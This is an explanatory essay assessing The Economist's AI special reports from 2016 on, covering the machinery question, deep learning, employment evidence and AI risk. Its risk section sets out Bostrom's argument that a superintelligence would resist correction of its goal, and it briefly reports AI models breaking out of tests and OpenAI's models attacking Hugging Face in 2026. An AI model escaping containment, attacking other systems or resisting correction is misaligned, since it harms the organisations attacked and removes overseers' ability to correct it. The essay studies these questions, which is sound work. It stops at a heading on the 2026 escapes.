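# The Economist's special reports on AI: what they argued from 2016 on, and how their predictions held up

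## What are these reports, and what was the "machinery question"?

The Economist, an international weekly that covers politics, business and science, published three long reports on artificial intelligence between 2016 and 2020. Neural networks had begun to beat older methods by then, but the chatbots of the 2020s did not yet exist, so the reports are a good record of what informed people expected. Tom Standage wrote the first, "The return of the machinery question", which he named after a 19th-century British dispute over whether machines harm the working class.

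### Leaders, special reports and Technology Quarterlies

Almost nothing in The Economist has a byline. The paper says anonymity lets its many writers speak with one voice, and Semafor's *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* described the same house style in 2026. The clearest example is the leader, an unsigned editorial that states the paper's own position. Staff debate the leaders each week in meetings open to all the journalists.

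A special report is a set of linked articles on one subject. One person almost always writes the whole report and is named once, in the introductory line of the opening article. Kluth (2008), in *Why The Economist has no bylines*, put the usual length at about 13,000 words and compared the reports to small books. Kluth, who wrote for the paper at the time, was annoyed that most readers thought different people had written the chapters. The Technology Quarterly is a similar section on an emerging technology. Tom Standage became its editor in 2003 (Edge, *Tom Standage*).

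Predictions in leaders are The Economist's own, while those in special reports are their authors', though the editors chose to print them. Many of the best-known numbers came from other sources. Standage (2016), in *The return of the machinery question*, cited a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. He also cited a forecast by the bank Merrill Lynch of a $9trn saving in employment costs by 2025. Summaries can easily omit these sources. Josué García Veiga's summary of the accompanying leader, written for the economic research institute of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, listed the 47% as a fact without mentioning Oxford.

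The three reports are:

- June 2016: "The return of the machinery question", a special report by Tom Standage on AI, jobs and the risks of AI.
- March 2018: a special report by Alexandra Suich Bass on AI in business.
- June 2020: a Technology Quarterly by Tim Cross on the limits of AI.

At least two more have followed, both Technology Quarterlies from 2024. Loder (2024), in *Health and AI*, covered medicine in five articles. Technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2024) counted six, probably because he included the leader. That September, Shailesh Chitnis wrote an issue on AI chips. It opened with *AI has returned chipmaking to the heart of computer technology* (The Economist, 2024) and also included *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (The Economist, 2024).

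The paper has also covered AI at length outside these formats. In 2023, one of its newsletters, *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence*, introduced an expanded science section on large AI models. Another, *The economics of superintelligence*, introduced the cover package of the 2025 summer issue.

### Ricardo changes his mind

The textile workers known as Luddites began breaking machines in 1811. Most economists thought the workers were mistaken, and David Ricardo, the leading English economist of his day, at first agreed. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he said he had been wrong.

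He had believed that a labour-saving machine makes goods cheaper, which benefits everyone who buys them. Displaced workers would find other jobs, because the capital that had employed them would still exist and its owner would want to use it to employ someone. The only drawback would be the trouble of changing trades.

Ricardo came to think that he had confused a country's gross produce, which is everything it makes in a year and has to feed the workers, with its net income, the part left over as profit and rent. He had assumed that whenever net income rose, gross produce rose too, but he then used simple arithmetic to show why it need not.

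Suppose a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for supporting workers. In an ordinary year the workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 of profit. If he sets half of the workers to building a machine for one year, he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but he takes his usual £2,000 profit out of the necessaries, so he has only £5,500 to support workers the next year instead of £13,000. The people whom the other £7,500 employed become redundant. The capitalist loses nothing as long as the machine keeps his profit at £2,000.

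Ricardo credited part of this to John Barton, whose 1817 pamphlet argued that the demand for labour depends on capital spent on wages, not on capital invested in equipment.

In his post on the 2016 report, Wladawsky-Berger defines the machinery question by quoting Ricardo on workers' belief that machinery is "frequently detrimental to their interests". He omits the rest of the sentence, in which Ricardo agreed with the workers, writing that their opinion was "not founded on prejudice and error".

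Ricardo did not oppose machinery, however. His example assumes that the machine arrives suddenly, but he thought that in practice inventions come gradually and most machines are funded by new savings rather than by the wages of people already at work. He also thought that higher profits make it easier to save, and so to hire again later. He warned governments against discouraging machinery because capital would go abroad. One weakness of his example is that it relies on the idea that wages come from a stock of goods set aside in advance, which later economists abandoned.

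John Maynard Keynes returned to the worry in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren". He described "a new disease", technological unemployment, which sets in when ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He immediately called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment", though people often quote his description as a warning. He predicted that within a century living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher and people might work 15 hours a week.

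Neither Ricardo nor Keynes forecast the end of work. Ricardo had shown that a machine could be profitable for its owner and still leave workers worse off, at least for some time, and Keynes treated the problem as one of speed. In *Is this time different*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr sorts modern anxieties about technology into three kinds. The first, which is very close to theirs, is that machines will widely replace workers, raising unemployment and inequality in the short run even if everyone gains in the end. Mokyr classes this view as optimistic because it assumes that technology will keep improving.

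Economists mostly stopped worrying about the machinery question because, as Wladawsky-Berger tells it, each wave of fear passed and new technology created more jobs than it destroyed. Standage used his title to say that the question had returned.

### The plan of the 2016 report

Standage's background suited him to frame AI this way. He studied engineering and computing at Oxford and joined the paper in 1998 as science correspondent, according to SXSW London's *Tom Standage*, and one of his history books, *The Victorian Internet*, is about the telegraph. His report ran as six articles in the issue of June 25th 2016. Much of what follows draws on David Aguilar's Spanish summaries of three of them, written for the Mexican institute.

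The opening article, which shares the report's title, raises the questions of whether AI will cause mass unemployment and whether it might even destroy mankind. It also explains why people were asking these questions in 2016. Deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on examples instead of programming rules by hand, was already used in search engines, spam filters, web translation, voice commands and the detection of card fraud. Spending on AI companies reached a record $8.5bn in 2015, nearly four times the 2010 figure, according to the data-analysis firm Quid, and the technology giants were hiring the best researchers from universities.

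"From not working to neural networking" then explains the technology. The next article, The Economist's *Automation and anxiety* (2016), is about jobs. It begins in a San Francisco office, where the head of a startup called Enlitic is looking at medical scans that deep learning can help read.

"Re-educating Rita" is about schooling. In an excerpt in Innovation Toronto's *Re-educating Rita*, Mokyr complains that education treats people like clay, shaped once and then baked, when it should treat them like putty. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, adds that college cannot equip anyone for the next 40 years. The Economist's *Frankenstein’s paperclips* (2016) covers the danger of AI running out of control and more immediate ethical problems such as face recognition. Most of the technologists it quotes played down the danger of AI running out of control. "Answering the machinery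 question" closes the report.

The same issue had a leader on the subject, *March of the machines* (2016). According to García Veiga's summary, it argues that technology has ended up creating more jobs than it destroyed, that the transition could still be painful, and that governments should help with retraining and a more flexible welfare system. Because it is a leader, these views are The Economist's and not just Standage's.

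### How the report explained deep learning

According to Aguilar, The Economist's *From not working to neural networking* (2016) begins by explaining that researchers had stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" because it promised more than they could deliver. The ImageNet Challenge, a contest in which programs compete to recognise and label pictures, brought the term back.

| Year | Accuracy of the winning system |
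|---|---|
| 2010 | 72% |
| 2012 | 85% |
| 2015 | 96% |

Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto produced the jump in 2012 using deep learning. People score about 95%, and by 2015 the machines scored higher.

The contest marked an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. The human score came from very few people. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, reported in 2015 that one trained annotator had mislabelled 5.1% of 1,500 pictures. The task also suited machines, because the thousand categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog. The programs did improve rapidly, but the claim that they were "better than people" applied to one unusual test, not to sight in general.

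The method was decades old, but it began to work once researchers had far more examples and much faster chips. An artificial neural network has an input layer that takes in data, an output layer that gives the answer, and hidden layers in between. "Deep" means that there are many hidden layers. Each artificial neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function f. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. Training finds good weights. The network produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce it, and the cycle repeats millions of times.

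The article describes three ways of training. In supervised learning, the network trains on examples that people have labelled, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. In unsupervised learning, it trains on many examples and nobody tells it what to look for. In reinforcement learning, it acts in an environment, gets an occasional reward, and adjusts itself to earn more of it. Video games suit this method because they supply both the environment and the score.

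The main example was AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. Three months before the report, it had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The article presents AlphaGo as a reinforcement-learning system made of several modules, two of them deep neural networks. One network proposed promising moves, and the other estimated who was winning. The "reinforcement-learning" label slightly simplifies how AlphaGo was trained, because it first learned to imitate human players from records of their games, which is supervised learning, and only then improved by playing against itself.

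### What happened to its expectations

The article's main prediction was that the next stage would be transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do better at another. Standage pointed to MetaMind, a startup that was training one system on many tasks so that learning each would help with the others. He was right, and the shift went further than he predicted. The standard approach in the 2020s is to train one very large model on broad data and then adapt it to a wide range of tasks.

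The article describes general AI as a goal of researchers such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Richard Socher of MetaMind, who wanted one system that could do a wide range of tasks instead of a new system for each. Today's large language models fit that description. The 2025 newsletter defines artificial general intelligence more strictly, as AI that can outcompete the average human at all cognitive tasks. Some of the people building it expected to reach that level by 2027.

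Standage also reported that Nvidia's graphics chips, designed for video games, were already being used to train neural networks, and that Google and IBM were designing their own chips. Eight years later Chitnis wrote a whole Technology Quarterly about such hardware. In his opening article, he wrote that the computing needed to train leading systems had doubled every 20 months before 2010 but was by then doubling every six, and that Nvidia had become the third-most valuable company in the world.

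A related judgement held up less well. Google, Facebook and others were giving away their AI software. According to the article, this openness attracted recruits, and the companies could share the software without losing their advantage because they kept huge stores of user data. But language models learned mostly from public text, and computing power proved at least as scarce as data.

The report predates large language models. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind these models, a year later, in June 2017. A large language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the article's three kinds of training. Nobody labels the text, as in unsupervised learning, but each next word serves as the right answer, as in supervised learning, and developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards.

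It would be unfair to blame Standage for this, because people who followed language technology closely did not see it coming either. Lane Greene wrote a Technology Quarterly on the subject in January 2017. According to the summary in getAbstract's *The Economist Summaries and Reviews*, he reported that computers had made great progress in translation and speech but still did not understand what language means. The paper's 2023 newsletter described a model that had passed the American bar exam in the 90th percentile.

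## Was the 2016 report right about jobs?

The 2016 report has been mostly right about jobs so far. The Economist expected AI to change jobs more often than abolish them, and thought the transition would probably be faster than in the 19th century. Ten years later there is no mass unemployment. But one of the report's main examples is now evidence against its argument, and young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI have begun to fall behind.

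### Why automation can create jobs

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. The product then costs less to make, so its price falls and people buy more of it. Someone still has to do the tasks the machine cannot do, and that work becomes more valuable because each hour of it yields more output. Economists call this effect complementarity. Wladawsky-Berger quotes David Autor, an economist at MIT: "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it."

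The report relied on the economist James Bessen for its evidence. Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) describes a warehouse near Boston where robots bring shelves to workers, who pick out items and box them. Each robot does the work of one and a half people, but people still do the picking. Bessen also analysed the American workforce from 1982 to 2012 and found that employment grew faster in occupations that used computers more, such as graphic design. Part of that growth came at the expense of less computerised occupations in the same industry, so some workers still lost out.

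His best-known example is weaving. Over the 19th century, the amount of coarse cloth that an American weaver could make in an hour rose 50-fold. The report adds that the labour in each yard fell by 98%, which is the same fact put another way, since one-fiftieth is 2%. Yet the number of weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. If four times as many weavers worked the same hours and each made 50 times as much, they produced about 200 times as much cloth. (This is rough, because the 50-fold rise covers the whole century and the quadrupling only 70 years of it.)

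According to Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), demand for cloth grew because people who had owned one set of clothes could now own several, and they also hung curtains and upholstered their furniture. Demand also grew with the American population, which rose about sixfold between 1830 and 1900, so weavers became a smaller share of the population.

If people buy a quantity Q and one worker makes an amount A in an hour, the hours of work are L = Q/A. Employment therefore grows only if demand grows faster than productivity. In weaving, demand grew 200-fold and productivity 50-fold, so the hours of work grew fourfold. If demand had grown only 20-fold, weavers would have had 40% (20/50) of their original work.

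Economists usually put the condition in terms of prices. If the price falls in proportion to the labour in each unit, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by about ε% (the elasticity of demand), then L is proportional to A^(ε − 1). As A rises, jobs grow if ε is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

The elasticity of demand changes over time. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) used two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars to show that automation first raised employment in these industries and later cut it. At first, people bought far more of the product as it got cheaper. Eventually they had enough, and further gains in productivity meant fewer workers. Employment in textiles, the report's main example, grew for about a century, as the report's argument would predict, and then fell.

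The argument also fails if a machine takes over every task in a job, because extra demand then creates work only for machines. Even when total employment rises, the people who lose their jobs may not get the new ones. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply once the mechanised loom spread, which put many thousands of artisans out of work.

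### Bank tellers and radiologists

The report's modern example was the bank teller. By 2010 the United States had about 400,000 cash machines, yet the number of tellers had risen from 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more of their time on sales and customer service. But the number of tellers grew by only 10% over those 30 years, while total American employment grew by about 40%.

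The number of teller jobs has since fallen sharply. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the drop since 2010 at nearly 30%, and the drop in job postings at almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% decline by 2035. It attributes the decline to the reverse of the process the report described. New branches used to create teller jobs, but customers now deposit cheques by phone, and banks are closing branches.

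The essayist David Oks, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues more broadly that "It is paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers." Cash machines automated one task in bank branches, while smartphones made the branches themselves less necessary. I think Oks overstates this, since automating a single task also destroys jobs when demand is inelastic, but he is right about paradigm replacement, which the report's example left out.

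Radiologists are a better case for the report. "Automation and anxiety" opens with medical scans at Enlitic. A few months after it appeared, Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, said that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton, not The Economist, predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

It was wrong about employment. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in radiology. Average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015, even though regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for reading scans. Mousa cited a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, and doctors tend to order more scans when reading is faster.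 Regulators and insurers are also reluctant to let software work alone, which protects the job. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### The forecasts that the report quoted

Frey and Osborne's 47% measures what machines might be able to do. They did not predict how many jobs would disappear. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to score 702 occupations. They called an occupation "high risk" if it scored above 70%, and counted everyone who worked in it. They thought automation might be possible in "perhaps a decade or two", which from 2013 means 2023 to 2033.

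A 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the figure at 9%. Prospect's *Droids won't steal your job; they could make you rich* (2017) explains that the estimates differ because the OECD study looked at the tasks individual workers do instead of at whole occupations. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92% risk, but only 4% of them work without face-to-face contact or group work. Bookkeepers got 98%, though three-quarters could not do their jobs without dealing with other people.

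Low unemployment does not settle which estimate was better, because both describe what is technically possible. The OECD's method was more careful, but its assumption that human contact protects a job looks weaker now that chatbots deal with customers. American employment in customer service has fallen by roughly 10% since January 2023, according to The Economist's figures in Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026). Tawil also describes a test built from professional tasks that took people seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. Frey and Osborne's list of vulnerable workers oddly included models and manicurists, but they may turn out to be closer than the OECD on what machines can do.

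The Merrill Lynch forecast is easier to judge because its date has passed. In 2015 the bank predicted that robotics and AI would have an annual "impact value" of $14trn to $33trn within ten years. According to Chatham House, the $9trn saving in employment costs that the report quoted was part of the upper figure, at the optimistic end of the range.

Nothing close to the predicted $9trn happened. World output was roughly $115trn in 2025 and about half of that went to workers, so $9trn would have been around 15% of global pay. Instead, the United States added about 3m white-collar jobs between late 2022 and early 2026. Economists still disagree about whether AI has raised productivity. Tawil mentions that Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman see an effect in the statistics, while Quiggin (2026), in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, sees very little.

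### Was the transition faster?

In the 19th century, decades passed before wages fully reflected industrialisation, and governments took a century to respond with new education and welfare systems. The Economist's 2016 leader predicted a faster transition this time because technologies spread more quickly than they did 200 years ago.

AI has spread quickly. Within about three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, close to 50% of American workers said in surveys that they used AI. Its effect on employment is much harder to see, and the most detailed evidence is about people at the start of their careers.

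*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5m and 5m full-time workers each month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model could help with or do.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

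Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people mainly use it to assist their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This roughly fits the 2016 report's argument, though the report did not predict such a clear split by age. One possible reason for the split is that AI is good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, but worse at what people learn from years of practice.

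Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise several of the serious objections themselves, the biggest of which concerns education. In firms they could follow from 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well left 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But AI may be affecting the very jobs that graduates do, in which case the education adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The researchers also found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

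Timing is another problem. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises this objection, and the payroll data also show exposed and less exposed jobs diverging during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap had returned to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has widened since, long after interest rates peaked. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

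Other studies disagree about how much AI has reduced early-career employment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces before and after they adopted AI and found that adoption was not the main cause of the fall in early-career employment, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). But *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) describes a study of job postings by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, in which firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study that also found slower junior hiring at firms exposed to AI.

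Even people in the AI industry read the evidence differently. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

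The Economist was therefore right that the technology would spread faster. It was also right about the disruption if AI is causing even half of the gap among young workers, because that gap opened in under four years. The data cannot yet show whether AI is causing that much of it.

### What happened to the advice

The 2016 proposals assumed that many people would have to change jobs. The Economist wanted more on-the-job training and lifelong learning, with wider use of online courses and simulations that resemble video games. It also recommended Danish "flexicurity", under which firms can hire and fire easily while the state supports unemployed people as they retrain. Workers would keep their pensions, health care and other benefits when they moved between employers. García Veiga's summary of The Economist's leader also lists a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a possible way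 to strengthen the safety net.

Governments have done little of this on a large scale. One exception is Singapore, which in 2024 gave every citizen aged 40 or over S$4,000 to spend on training courses. In the United States, most people of working age still get health insurance through an employer, and unemployment insurance lasts up to 26 weeks in most states. Labour experts told *The New York Times* in May 2026 that unemployment insurance would probably miss many of the workers most at risk from AI, according to the forum post *US Safety Net Not Ready 4 AI*. Brookings lists a "right to retraining" among newer state-level ideas, which it calls promising but not yet widely understood.

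Retraining also has a poor record. Tawil writes that policymakers failed to effectively retrain or compensate workers who lost their jobs to robots and foreign trade, and suggests piloting wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. The Stanford data suggest that many of the young people affected never got a job, so flexicurity, which helps people who have lost one, is poorly suited to them.

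No country has adopted a basic income, though there have been trials. In the largest American one, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. Critics worry about that effect on a larger scale. A Chicago Booth article argues that if AI removes many jobs but not all, generous support will force employers to offer higher wages, which will discourage them from creating the jobs that still need people.

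### The Economist's later line

The Economist kept to its 2016 view for most of the next decade. In May 2025 it ran an article called "Why AI hasn't taken your job", and in its issue of January 31st 2026 it told readers to stop panicking and start preparing. Wladawsky-Berger summarises another article in that issue, which used the old argument about tasks, with newer numbers, to explain why AI would not wipe out white-collar jobs. Employment of project managers and information-security experts had risen by about 30% since late 2022, while the number of secretaries and administrative assistants had fallen by 20%. In the same issue, The Economist warned that electricity took 40 to 50 years to raise productivity in factories, which is hard to reconcile with its 2016 prediction of a fast transition.

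In its issue of May 16th 2026, The Economist (2026) published a leader titled "Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse". The paper's view had changed less than the title suggests. It still saw no evidence that AI was destroying large numbers of jobs, but it thought the models were improving so fast that governments should build a better safety net without waiting for proof. The options again included flexicurity, and now also partial nationalisation of AI companies.

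Some prominent economists were moving in the same direction. Platformer reported that Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Nobel laureates who had been sceptical about AI, signed a statement that summer urging policymakers to take its potential for disruption more seriously. But in a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, half expected no net change in jobs and five expected losses.

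By September 4th The Economist was saying that mass job losses from AI had been delayed. It estimated that AI had created about 1m American jobs, while employers had attributed roughly 200,000 lay-offs to AI since mid-2023. Unemployment was 4.1%, and the gap between the rate for 20-to-24-year-olds and the overall rate was close to its smallest in decades.

Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, as Quiggin argues about the airline Qantas, so the figure of 200,000 lay-offs could be too high. But it also leaves out people whom firms never hired, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of the damage came from reduced hiring. The estimate of new jobs depends on a guess about how many engineers and software developers there would have been without AI. Some of the other new jobs are in building data centres and will last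 only as long as the construction boom.

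## Was the 2016 report right about AI risk?

The 2016 report was less accurate about AI risk than about jobs. It was right that face recognition and autonomous weapons would cause trouble long before any superintelligence did. But its article on the subject, "Frankenstein's paperclips", had a subtitle that began "Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control". Ten years later the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, after AI models had broken out of tests and into other companies' computers.

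### The paperclip argument

The paperclip example comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom imagined one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Its goal would give it no reason to spare people, though it would not hate them.

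The argument behind the story starts from the premise that intelligence and goals are separate, so a machine could be brilliant at planning and still have a trivial goal. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, because a version with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. A superintelligence would probably also have no rivals, so its resistance would succeed. A well-meaning team that made a mistake in the original goal might therefore never be able to correct it.

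Bostrom did not claim that any of this was close, but he thought the stakes were so high that even a small chance of superintelligence arriving soon deserved serious thought. He concluded in the 2003 paper that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

One weak point is the step about resisting change, which assumes a machine with a single, clearly defined top goal. Bostrom acknowledged that humans don't work like that, and it isn't clear that today's language models do.

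### Did the replies answer it?

According to Aguilar's summary, The Economist quoted Andrew Ng of Baidu, who compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. Ng gave his reasons in a longer answer that HuffPost republished, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He wrote that nearly all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, which is limited by the supply of labelled data. He saw no "realistic path to AI threatening humanity" and thought policymakers were wasting resources on a nonexistent problem.

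This reply is mostly about timing. At a conference in March 2016, Ng admitted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He did not object to committees studying the question, but he did not want to sit on one.

The Mars comparison also assumes that early work would be useless, but researchers can study how to control a machine before they build it. Bostrom argued for starting early in an interview with the *Financial Times*, Thornhill (2016), *Artificial intelligence*. He said that the problem might turn out to be hard, and that it would be "a stupid place to be" if people reached the brink of human-level AI and found they had started too late. He thought the work made sense whether the risk was 1% or 80%.

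Ng's reason for expecting a long wait soon became outdated, because large language models do not need labelled data. He later gave another reason, that he saw no clear path to sentient AI (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). But Bostrom's argument does not depend on sentience, because a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything.

The article also reported that some researchers blamed the fear on science fiction. Science fiction may explain why people picture killer robots, but that does not reveal a flaw in Bostrom's argument.

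### Would it help to spread AI widely?

A more substantial answer in the article was that the danger lay in highly centralised machines. If AI were spread among many people, one system that went wrong would do less damage. This does address Bostrom's argument, which depends on a machine without rivals, but it works only if progress is gradual enough for rivals to keep up. Bostrom thought the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days.

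The article's example was OpenAI, a non-profit research group that Elon Musk and others founded in December 2015 with more than $1bn in funding and a plan to publish all its results. The Economist also reported the objection that spreading AI widely could make it harder to control and regulate. Bostrom agreed. He told Thornhill that nobody wanted to give away the software for lethal autonomous weapons, and he worried about dictators getting better surveillance tools.

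OpenAI soon became less open. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training data. In 2025 it published two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but it has kept its strongest models closed.

AI spread widely anyway, through other companies. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security researcher Schneier (2026) argued that attempts to control it are now futile because any lead American companies have is only a few months. That supports the objection in the 2016 article. But Schneier also gave an example of restriction causing harm. When OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could not use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the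 attack.

Companies still disagree about openness. The same week OpenAI disclosed the attack, a large coalition of technology companies signed a letter supporting powerful open-weight models, which it called essential for competition and cybersecurity. The newsletter post *The Agents are Escaping* argued that the two events contradict each other, because someone has to be liable when AI agents do damage.

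### Face recognition and autonomous weapons

The Economist thought other ethical problems were more pressing, including face recognition. An app called FindFace could identify a stranger from a photo by searching social-network profiles. The best algorithm, from Baidu, was right 99.77% of the time on a standard test, compared with 97.64% for people. The Economist warned that people might become unable to go anywhere in public anonymously, and that a government could work out years later who had attended a protest.

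This was a good prediction. NtechLab, the Russian company behind FindFace, later supplied face recognition for Moscow's cameras. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a protester, and the city's police arrested him within days. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that using face recognition against him had violated his rights. The European Union has since restricted live face recognition by police and banned companies from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures online. In America, Clearview AI has collected billions of pictures this way and sells searches to police forces.

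The article presented two researchers' opposing views on AI weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted a complete ban on military uses of AI. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued that machines could behave more ethically than soldiers because they would not rape, loot or make poor judgements under stress.

Bengio wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but formal United Nations talks, which began in 2017, have not produced a treaty. Arkin's hope remains untested, because armies have mainly wanted autonomy for other reasons. Some drones in Ukraine, for example, can finish an attack by themselves when jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

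Both of the article's worries came up in one dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of its Claude models, but the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that the government would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon also threatened to use a Cold War-era law to make the company hand over an unrestricted version. Courts have since disagreed about whether the government's actions were lawful.

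### What did "techies" believe?

The subtitle described many researchers accurately. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent researchers regarded his basic views as implausible or as a distraction. But some well-known sceptics accepted part of the argument. According to a forum discussion called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues once it was.

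A few months after the special report, a separate dispute in *MIT Technology Review* showed how easy it was to misread expert opinion. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. When he surveyed researchers about when superintelligence would arrive, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

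In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. They wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

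Dafoe and Russell made the stronger case in this exchange, but their survey evidence was also weak. Only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied, and a "bad" outcome did not have to involve machines out of control. Etzioni apologised for quoting a colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

Later surveys were larger. In one from 2022, which The Economist cited the following year, 48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, while 25% put the risk at zero. The median was 5%, according to *Technology and society. How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (Carmona, 2023), a Spanish summary of The Economist's leader. A survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023 found the same median. In each survey, fewer than one in five of the people contacted replied, and nobody has a reliable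 way to calculate such a probability. Still, The Economist would have been more accurate if it had written that techies disagreed and that most thought the problem was far off.

One reader on an online forum who feared superintelligence complained that the article played down the risk, but thought it significant that The Economist had published it at all.

### The escapes of 2026

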